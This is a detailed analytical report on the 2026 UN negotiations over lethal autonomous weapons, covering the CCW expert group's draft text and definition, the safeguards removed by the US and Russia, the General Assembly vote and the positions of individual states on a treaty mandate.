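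In the transcript of the United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026), a speaker argued for accountability in general terms, describing a world in which it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for errors and breaches of the rules. The speaker called the November conference "the clearest path available" for states to move to negotiations on a binding instrument.

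Later appeals made the same argument. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that on 13 November Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called on states to agree binding rules "before it is too late". Semblen quotes Türk as saying that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a person survives, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC president, as saying that states must not hand the future of warfare to machines. On the opening day, AsiaOne's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), another Associated Press report, said that Pope Leo XIV, the UN Secretary-General and advocacy groups were treating the question as existential.

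The officials do not mention Zaporizhzhia in these quoted remarks. It is unclear whether officials did so elsewhere, or whether Ukraine or another government raised the deaths at the General Assembly in October or in Geneva. Journalists, academics and campaigners invoked the case most clearly in public.

Officials had good reasons to be careful. An organisation that had not confirmed any battlefield use could hardly present one strike as proven, especially when nearly all the evidence came from one side in a war. Ukraine's former defence minister had said in July that the country had tested a fully autonomous system, so a Ukrainian diplomat who cited the strike would have invited questions about those tests.

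Russia also put pressure on observers in Geneva. Løvold reports that at a CCW meeting on 13 November, Russia's delegate accused the EU of abusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion". Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, on condition that they spoke "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained of a breach, the slot would end. Under those terms, a campaigner who named a Russian strike could have deprived every other observer of the chance to speak. Ukraine could still have raised the strike because it is a party to the convention.

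Campaigners also had arguments that did not depend on any single attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, or about 55 per cent of its parties. Stop Killer Robots gave a higher figure, more than 120 countries, according to Semblen, but it was counting states that had indicated support for a binding treaty, some of which may not have been ready to start negotiating one.

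In October, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited the votes of 163 states for a General Assembly resolution as evidence of broad concern, and asked supporters to press for a strong negotiating mandate. Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

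### The objection from Kherson

The best objection to this use of the deaths is the example of Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine where Russian pilots have hunted civilians with drones for years. The Slugger O'Toole essay raised it on 20 August, days before the Times report appeared.

The essay begins with an attack on 4 August. Yuriy, a 52-year-old street trader, was laying out vegetables at a market when a drone turned toward him. A human operator was watching him on a live feed and made every decision in the attack. Yuriy held up a handful of garlic to the camera to show that he was selling food, but the operator detonated the drone. Yuriy survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

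This was part of a much larger campaign. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks along the right bank of the Dnipro river amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians in the ten months it examined. The essay argues that all of these attacks had the continuous human control that treaty supporters want to preserve, and that this control "supplied the intent for the crime rather than preventing it".

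The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people, and its software selected none of them as targets. Ordinary drones do far more harm in Kherson and elsewhere. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and describes the drones there as semi-autonomous. A reader who knew only the coverage of Zaporizhzhia could easily misunderstand how drones usually kill civilians.

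Some advocacy made this worse. In June 2025, UN News (2025) introduced the case for regulating autonomous weapons by citing the attacks in Kherson. Human pilots carried out those attacks, so requiring human control would not have stopped them.

The essay also argues that the main problem is enforcement. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, and investigators often know who carried them out. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten servicemen of one Russian regiment over drone attacks in the Kherson region, but had to serve the notices in absentia. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction but little prospect of bringing a defendant to trial. A new treaty would face the same obstacle. The essay suggests that, for the next few years, export controls and minimum standards for guidance systems would probably protect more civilians than an agreed definition of autonomy.

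Supporters of a treaty reply that human cruelty is a reason not to give the same power to machines that no court can prosecute. The essay accepts this and still favours a treaty. It objects only to relying so heavily on one principle, human control, to protect civilians.

A second reply is that autonomous drones could be used on a larger scale than piloted ones, and the Zaporizhzhia deaths support this. Piloted drones each need a trained person for the whole flight, and most give off radio signals that defenders can detect or jam. The Molniya that killed the three civilians needed no pilot in flight and gave off no signal. If Russia used such drones to hunt people in Kherson, it could send more of them than it has pilots, and residents would get less warning. The present death toll from piloted drones is therefore a poor guide to how many people autonomous ones could kill.

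Autonomous drones could also make the crimes harder to prove. The UN commission built much of its case on more than 300 videos and over 600 posts on Telegram, a messaging service, and much of this material came from the perpetrators. A drone with no transmitter sends no video to its crew, so they may have nothing to post. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators relied on wreckage and on drone computers that Russia had failed to encrypt but can easily encrypt in future.

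## What had governments agreed before November?

Before the conference, governments had agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon and on the principle that existing law applies to it. Both are in the expert group's September report. Governments had agreed on very little that would change what an army may do. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that had wide support but no legal force.

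### How the group wrote the text

In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, combined the states' proposals into a draft called the rolling text. He kept revising it until September 2026. He described the process a week after the adoption, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), includes the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen a paragraph that the others thought they had settled months earlier. UNODA (2026) lists another rolling text in June and drafts of the final report on 7 July and 3 September.

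By Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, most speakers could accept the draft. South Korea's delegate said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the text "a minimum substantive basis", and Brazil warned that weakening it further would be untenable, according to another transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

On Friday evening the group still had no agreement. The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline, and sent the delegates back to a meeting room at half past seven. The report they adopted that night was weaker than Thursday's draft, but neither Switzerland nor Brazil blocked it. This was the last session under the group's mandate, so an objection would probably have left the review conference with no agreed text.

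### The definition

The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it destroys objects instead of killing people.

The September report keeps the core of this definition but bases it on what a weapon "is capable of" doing. According to a UN transcript, the chair said for the record on the last evening that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A government therefore could not easily avoid the definition by calling a drone remotely piloted if it also had an autonomous mode.

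Governments found it harder to settle how much a person can decide in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous. The chair said a weapon still counts as autonomous if its users give it a category of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which ones to attack. He contrasted this with an attack on a specific group chosen by the planners, such as one enemy formation. A weapon used that way apparently falls outside the definition. The distinction matters for the Zaporizhzhia drone because its crew chose the petrol station but left software to select what to hit there.

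States can revise the provisional definition in later talks. Even so, the American delegate said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us".

### What the text bans and what it restricts

The text has two tiers. It prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others.

The December draft would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and any use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians. International humanitarian law already forbids all of this, so the first tier would ban almost no weapon that armies can lawfully use today.

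The Red Cross went further in a working paper for the final session, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a civilian building that soldiers are using.

The chair removed one of the December prohibitions on 3 September, before the final night. It covered making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the softer "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

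For weapons that remain lawful, the December draft listed measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations"
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
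- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or neutralises itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

A week after the adoption, several delegations listed what the final version lacked. Panama mentioned ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France mentioned limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, legal reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability. The limit on changing missions was probably dropped in the last hours, since Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on Friday evening.

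| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that "can" select and attack without an operator's intervention | A weapon that "is capable of" doing so |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
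| Weapon changing its own mission | Not without human intervention | Left for later talks |
| Legal review after major modifications | States should carry one out | Left for later talks |

### Human judgement and control

States had long disagreed about the human role in the use of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will (2025) described technical debates in September 2025 over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The December draft kept the phrase.

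By the end, delegates were using a different phrase. Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment" on the last evening, and the American delegate used the same words a week later. In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement, which leaves room to argue that a machine can exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states during the final session to apply "human" to both control and judgement.

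Neither phrase requires a person to approve each attack. Italy's delegate said people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that the words do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A commander could therefore argue that setting the area, the duration and the kinds of target before launch was enough.

### What the United States and Russia had removed

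On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours taking safeguards out of the text. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents that it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). It named these deletions:

- a requirement that the weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
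- a clause obliging users to take ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike

The delegates made these changes in a closed session. The UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary by China's Xinhua news agency. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) reports that one source compared the process to death by a thousand paper cuts.

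The Post's account relies on anonymous sources, but governments confirmed much of it in public. Austria's delegate told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria did not name the delegations. Panama's complaint about ethics matches one of the three deletions the Post reported.

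IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) said that the two countries "forced" the removals. The word is fair because either country could have blocked the whole report by objecting, although every delegation formally accepted the removals.

The December draft already contained the ethics clause but not the words "predictable" and "reliable", so states must have added those words in 2026. They were still arguing about them two days before the deadline, including whether to soften them with qualifiers such as "sufficiently", according to the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026). Unlike the ethics clause, then, the words were a recent addition that states had never firmly agreed on when the United States and Russia blocked them.

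The third deletion is the most serious if the Post's description is exact, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the text. The December draft asked for a person to assess the legal obligations, not to check every target. A duty to check every target would come close to banning autonomous weapons, because the definition covers weapons that attack without that kind of intervention. The Post may have been summarising a looser requirement, such as a check on the kinds of target that the software could choose.

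### The reasons they gave

Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions. Their delegates did explain their general approach in the formal sessions.

On 3 September the American delegate argued that the text should state legal principles correctly and make clear when something was not a legal principle. States belong to different treaties, so a sentence that describes one state's duties may misdescribe another's. The chair acknowledged a related problem, saying that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

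This is a reasonable objection to presenting ethics or predictability as an existing legal duty, but a weaker reason for deleting the sentence. The non-binding December draft listed ethical considerations among the things states "should" ensure, and the group could have labelled them as good practice.

Russia opposed any new rules. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that existing law fully covers these weapons, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. He accepted that human control matters but said each state should decide what form it takes, a position that conflicts with almost any specific safeguard a treaty could require.

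The two governments held fairly similar positions in practice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both favour national guidelines over binding international rules and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement.

The American position is odd because the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, as Tan notes, contains provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva, including a reliance on human judgement when checking such systems. A government may accept a rule as its own policy, which it can change, but refuse to include it in an international text. In June President Trump ordered the policy updated within 90 days, but his administration had not published an update by late September.

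### A breakthrough or an empty text?

The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a "breakthrough". It also quoted Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

Both descriptions are fair. The text was an advance on the previous decade because the CCW's members had never before agreed on a definition, and the United States and Russia had now accepted one along with a list of prohibitions. But it was also a retreat from the draft that most delegations had been ready to accept on Thursday.

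Timing explains some of the difference. An AI-generated entry in a database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that the talks had stalled without consensus because of American and Russian opposition (OECD's *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation*). The overnight agreement made that out of date. The Post's account appeared three weeks later, and the outlets that retold it wrote about what the text had lost.

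Some governments also accepted the same text for opposite reasons, so it settled little between them. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, that every "must" only restated a state's existing duties, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

The agreed definition is still useful, because any future treaty needs one and this one is broad. But a broad definition is easier to accept when it has so few consequences for the weapons it covers, and states that resist strict rules may want a narrower one if negotiators attach real duties.

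The United States and Russia were obstacles to negotiations. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva that funds policy work, also named India and Israel among the main opponents, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

### The General Assembly vote

In October 2026 states voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. Press reports gave the result as 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* confirms the number in favour.

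This was almost certainly a vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. The committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly, or plenary, then votes on the drafts the committee approved. The earlier figures come from two reports by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and, for the plenary, from Human Rights Watch (2024).

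| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

If the Assembly kept to its 2024 timetable, the plenary vote would fall in early December 2026, after the Geneva conference. It is unclear whether that vote has taken place. The totals may change, as they did in 2024, when support rose by five between the two votes.

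The names of the five opponents and the nine abstainers are also unconfirmed. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed a related 2025 resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That does not establish who opposed this one, because states do not always vote the same way on both.

It is also unclear exactly what the 2026 resolution asked for. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The expert group had completed them by October 2026, so only the phrase about negotiations still applied.

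The resolution had the support of 163 states, but not all of them were necessarily ready to negotiate a treaty. In September, by Human Rights Watch's count, only 76 had backed negotiating one.

### Why neither text bound the conference

The September report could only make recommendations to the review conference. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state could endorse them in November and later reject them as the basis of a treaty. It also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the group's work should continue, so any state could still veto that decision.

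France and Portugal had both stressed before the adoption that the text was not a treaty. Panama wanted a binding protocol, but it too had reason to want this text to have no legal force, since a weak text could be worse for supporters of strict rules if it were binding. Panama warned that nobody should read the elements in a way that conflicted with existing law, and suggested that the conference merely take note of them.

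The General Assembly's resolution did not legally bind the conference either. Computer Weekly explains that only Security Council resolutions are binding. The CCW's members make their own decisions by consensus, however large the majority in the General Assembly.

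## Which states wanted what at the conference, and why?

About 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate them by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Several American allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, did not insist on a treaty and cared more about a result that the main military powers would accept.

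Governments explained their positions most fully in September 2026, when a preparatory committee discussed the next mandate a few days after the expert group adopted its report. The UN's automatic transcripts record what the delegates said, though for some speakers they give the interpreter's words. Much of the bargaining at the conference itself was private, so accounts of it rely heavily on unnamed diplomats and on campaigners who followed the talks.

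### The rival mandates

The new mandate had to settle how long the work would last, whether states would negotiate or only discuss, and whether the result would be binding. There were four main proposals.

| Sponsor | Deadline | Verb | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 2027, after 25 days of talks | Negotiate | Binding protocol |
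| Elmer Schialer of Peru, as committee chair | 2028, after 30 days of talks | Negotiate | Binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Unclear | Unclear | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Unclear | Non-binding |

The seven states' plan, working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.7, would have created an expert group open to all parties, which would meet three times in Geneva in 2027 and give a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The plan did not name any weapon to ban or restrict. Negotiators were to build on the elements in the September report, so a government could support the plan before deciding how strict the rules should be.

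Schialer, whose committee handled proposals for new protocols, released a draft on 23 October that gave negotiators a second year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the draft provided for 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The expert group had spent the same total, 30 days, on its elements since 2024. The seven states wanted 25 days in a single year, two and a half times the expert group's annual pace.

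Løvold works for Lex International, the Geneva fund that in September named the main opponents of a treaty, and the reports openly favour a treaty. They are still useful because they describe the draft texts in detail.

The claim that the United States proposed five years "to sort out a mandate" comes from Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who dismissed the proposal. Her remark appears in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The figure is plausible because the American delegate had asked for a "multi-year mandate" in September, and review conferences are usually five years apart.

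Under any of these mandates, a state could still have blocked the finished protocol or declined to join it. But the two stronger mandates would have committed all 128 parties to drafting treaty language by a fixed date. A government that disliked the result would then have had to object to particular rules, which is harder than objecting to negotiations in general.

### How many states supported what?

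Published counts of support range from about a dozen states to 163, because they measure different things.

About a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The majority backed Schialer's slower plan.

A growing number of states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper on behalf of 44 states. The number passed 70 during the expert group's March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September. These states had not necessarily endorsed a treaty, because the original joint statement called the text a sufficient basis for "negotiations of an instrument"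 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), and an instrument can be a political declaration.

Halfway through the week of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number at "some 100". The Express Tribune and Geo News, in articles both titled *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put it at around 100. The three news articles probably rest on one count, since they also name the same three opponents.

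Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The newspaper called it a "ban", which is too strong because the expert group's text would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

The higher figures include states that had no part in the decision. Løvold cites 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. The CCW has only 128 parties, and several of them oppose a treaty, so some of the 130 must be outside the CCW.

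On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", so a state could vote for it without wanting a treaty. According to Løvold, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel were the five states that voted against it.

A majority of the CCW's parties therefore wanted binding rules, even if some of the 98 states on the campaign's list were not members. It is much less certain how many of them would have insisted on a treaty at the risk of getting no agreement.

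### The seven sponsors

Brazil argued that the law had not kept up with weapons already in use. According to Bot Mutiny, Brazil's delegate told the other states on the Wednesday of the conference, "We are late in developing these norms", because armies were already using such weapons. ABC News reported that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". New Zealand had made a similar case in September, when its delegate said that the development and use of autonomous weapons were accelerating and that it was "high time" to negotiate a binding framework.

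Austria had a stronger legal argument. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law, according to the United Nations transcript. If each army decides for itself how much human control the law requires, two countries may disagree about whether the same drone is legal. This is a good reply to governments that consider existing law sufficient, because it accepts that existing law applies.

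Austria also opposed another round of discussions. The expert group had left several issues open in its last week, and the Austrian delegate said "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve them. In the general debate, Austria called a negotiating mandate "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative".

Belgium and Panama were also worried about the convention's future. Løvold reported that Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. Panama complained that states had turned consensus into a veto. It wanted a sixth protocol and said it was "inadmissible" that more than ten years of discussion had not led to negotiations.

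Panama's delegate said that if the new mandate only repeated the old one, the expert group should meet for at most five days, because Geneva's disarmament calendar was already full. Stop Killer Robots went further and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate a waste of resources.

Even the sponsors differed on whether a weak mandate was better than none, and Brazil was more willing to compromise. According to The Straits Times, Meyer said on the last scheduled day, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," and added that having no deal would be terrible for the world and the United Nations.

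### Other supporters of a treaty

South Africa wanted a "clear negotiating mandate" but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that the convention's strength was that it brought together states with different security interests and technology, and that competing forums would deepen their divisions. The delegate also argued that rising military spending and tension were reasons to negotiate.

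Sri Lanka valued consensus but said that it "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress", according to the United Nations transcript of the general debate. It wanted a treaty to prohibit weapons that operate outside human control and weapons that target people directly. The second prohibition, which the Red Cross had proposed, would go beyond the expert group's text.

Palestine also wanted to rule out any system designed or used to target human beings. Its delegate said that developers test such technologies mainly on populations of the global South, including Palestinians, and then market them abroad as "battle-tested". No other speaker in that debate gave this reason.

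Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, wanted a binding instrument inside the CCW but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. Such a combination was a possible compromise, since states could put the rules they agreed on into a protocol and leave technical standards to guidelines. But opponents could also use it to move the most important rules into the non-binding part.

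Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations" at the General Assembly in October, and Egypt asked for a fixed deadline. Egypt could not insist on one in Geneva, because it has not joined the CCW. According to Bot Mutiny, its delegates shouted at the chair on the last day because non-members were excluded from the negotiations.

### Pakistan

Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, wants a binding protocol, so support for a treaty extends beyond countries with little military power. In a statement to an earlier UN debate on conventional weapons, Pakistan said the CCW's work should lead to a new protocol that would "clearly spell out prohibitions and regulations". It had already proposed a legal instrument to the CCW, and it was one of the 44 states behind the working paper of November 2025.

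One of the two main reasons Pakistan gave was speed. In 2025 it asked what room was left for human judgement or diplomacy once warfare took place "at machine speed". This concern goes beyond the safety of civilians near a single drone, because if two armed neighbours both rely on machines that react within seconds, a clash could escalate before either government has time to decide how to respond.

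The other reason was fairness. Pakistan said that initiatives outside the UN could not replace the legitimacy of a body open to everyone, and that exclusive arrangements might deepen global divides. It also wanted to discuss aspects of military AI that humanitarian law does not cover. Løvold reported that Pakistan's delegate told the conference it faced "one defining decision" on which the convention's credibility depended.

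### China and Iran

China supports new rules, but its September statements were less definite than some November reports suggest. It told the preparatory committee that it supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". In the general debate it favoured new rules for such technologies and asked for a "commonly acceptable" plan for the next stage.

China did not ask for a treaty, a mandate to negotiate one, or a deadline. According to the transcript, it said it expected the conference to reach a mutually acceptable mandate "through consensus-based negotiations", but this referred to negotiating the mandate, not a treaty.

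In November China "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian. That would go further than its September statements. But the phrase could mean that China wanted a protocol or only that it would accept one, and the summary quotes no Chinese delegate.

Supporting a protocol in the CCW carried little risk for China. Because the CCW works by consensus, China could block any clause that restricted weapons it wanted, and it could decline to join the finished protocol. China also asked states to address security and humanitarian concerns "in a balanced way", which leaves room to oppose strict limits. Its support for making rules by consensus in the CCW therefore does not extend to any particular restriction on Chinese weapons.

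The same summary puts Iran in the same category, again without a quotation or a reason. Iran may have wanted a protocol or merely not objected to one.

### India

India wanted the expert group to continue without starting treaty negotiations. Its delegate supported a mandate with enough time to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". States could then also use the group to compare how they were applying the agreed elements at home.

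India gave three reasons for caution, according to the United Nations transcript. It said the technology was changing quickly and rules would have to keep pace. It said a framework should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses, or stigmatise new technology. It also said states "inhabit different security realities", so an instrument had to take account of everyone's concerns.

Changing technology is a reason to write rules that do not depend on a particular design, but a weak reason to wait, because the technology will still be changing in five years. The concern about research is more serious, since the software that finds a propane tank in a camera image resembles software with many civilian uses. But the expert group's text covered weapons and their use, and would not restrict image recognition in general.

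India's security argument is the hardest to answer. A government that expects to fight a well-armed neighbour may not want to give up a weapon that the neighbour could keep. India did not name any country. Pakistan's support for a protocol might reduce that worry, but China's is too vague to do so.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's position is hard to establish. The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were Ukrainian civilians, but Ukraine's former defence minister says the country has tested a fully autonomous system of its own.

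The main evidence for Ukraine's position is one phrase in Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, which includes Ukraine among "European and NATO states" that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. (Ukraine is not a member of NATO.) The summary gives no Ukrainian statement or reason, and does not specify whether Ukraine backed the one-year plan, the two-year plan or neither.

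Ukraine was not among the 44 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in November 2025, and there is no quoted statement from it. This suggests that Ukraine was not leading the campaign for a treaty, but it does not prove that Ukraine was opposed. The Netherlands was also missing from the list, and it had a good reason to stay neutral because its ambassador chaired the expert group.

Ukraine had reasons to want a protocol. Russia was using autonomous drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian government. A protocol might make such attacks easier to condemn and discourage other countries from supplying parts. Many of the European governments that support Ukraine also wanted negotiations.

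Joining might also have restricted Ukraine's military very little, because a protocol would not bind Ukraine in this war unless Russia accepted it too. Even then, the expert group's text would allow autonomous attacks on military targets, under conditions.

But Ukraine also had reasons to be careful. Its own army could use drones that resist jamming and need no pilot, and if Ukraine campaigned for strict limits while testing such drones in Crimea, Russia could accuse it of hypocrisy. Ukraine might therefore have supported a protocol quietly, which would fit the little that is known. The evidence indicates that Ukraine was willing to accept a protocol, but not that it demanded one because of the deaths.

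### Britain, France, Germany, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea

Reports disagree most about these six states. The wire reports name only the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that all six also resisted a binding new law and wanted a non-binding agreement instead. But Bot Mutiny's summary also describes European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or willing to accept one, and four of the six belong to NATO.

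The states' own words resolve part of this disagreement.

| State | One of the 44 ready to negotiate in November 2025? | Request or condition in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | A new mandate that could "command broad support" |
| France | Yes | A new mandate, possibly to negotiate, that all could accept |
| Germany | Yes | Further progress by consensus |
| Türkiye | No | No binding instrument |
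| Japan | No | More discussion, toward rules "that can command consensus" |
| South Korea | No | "Future discussions" within the CCW |

France and Germany had agreed to negotiate an instrument but had not promised a treaty. They could support negotiations and still prefer a non-binding result, so the two claims in the Guardian's report do not necessarily conflict. Their joint proposal with Britain, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, fits this reading.

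France was more explicit than Germany. Its delegate said the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but accepted that other states might disagree and offered to work toward one that everyone could accept. France also wanted experts to discuss the questions that the September report had left open. Germany's delegate praised the report and looked forward to "moving on", but did not specify what should come next.

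Britain revealed less about its position. Its delegate wanted to preserve the consensus reached in September and to keep using legal, military and technical expertise. Neither aim rules out a treaty, but Britain did not ask for one. Many voters might have accepted a firmer position. Løvold reported that 94 per cent of the people questioned in Britain favoured a treaty on AI weapons, in a survey published in October by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty.

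The Guardian's description fits Türkiye best, since it had already opposed a binding instrument when the expert group adopted its report.

Japan and South Korea made almost the same argument. Japan wanted norms that were "both universal and effective", and stressed that the CCW's 128 parties included the "major players". South Korea wanted to bring "all major states" into the process and warned that separate efforts would weaken the result. In September, neither country asked for a treaty or rejected one. The claim that they resisted binding law in November comes from the Guardian's report.

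This is the usual argument for deciding by consensus, but if a rule is only worth having when every major power accepts it, the most reluctant power decides how strict the rule can be.

Other European governments went further. Belgium, a NATO member, co-sponsored the one-year plan. Italy told the preparatory committee that the definition was broad enough to refine "in the negotiation of a future instrument", and recalled that it had begun the process three years earlier with higher ambitions. NATO had no single position, and 17 of its members were among the 44 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025.

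### Israel

Israel voted against the October resolution, and Reuters names it as an opponent of binding rules. These are the clearest signs of its position, but the reports that name Israel do not quote an Israeli delegate or give Israel's reasons.

They describe Israel, the United States and Russia as big arms-producing nations, which suggests a motive. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, similarly describes countries that have the technology as reluctant. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because China also has a large arms industry and was at least willing to accept a protocol, if the Guardian is right.

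### The United States

The United States argued that the expert group needed more time and that talks should focus on how existing law applies. In September its delegate called the group's report a "tremendous" accomplishment, then listed unfinished work, such as deciding when armies should review weapons they have modified.

The United States delegate asked for more sessions each year, with subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said these exchanges would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". The United States therefore did not rule out working on a text.

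The argument for more time has some merit. France also wanted further work on reviewing modified weapons, so the United States did not invent that gap. But American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the text in September, according to the Washington Post, so they were responsible for some of the gaps. Holding more sessions also did not require a distant deadline, since both treaty mandates provided for more days of talks each year than before.

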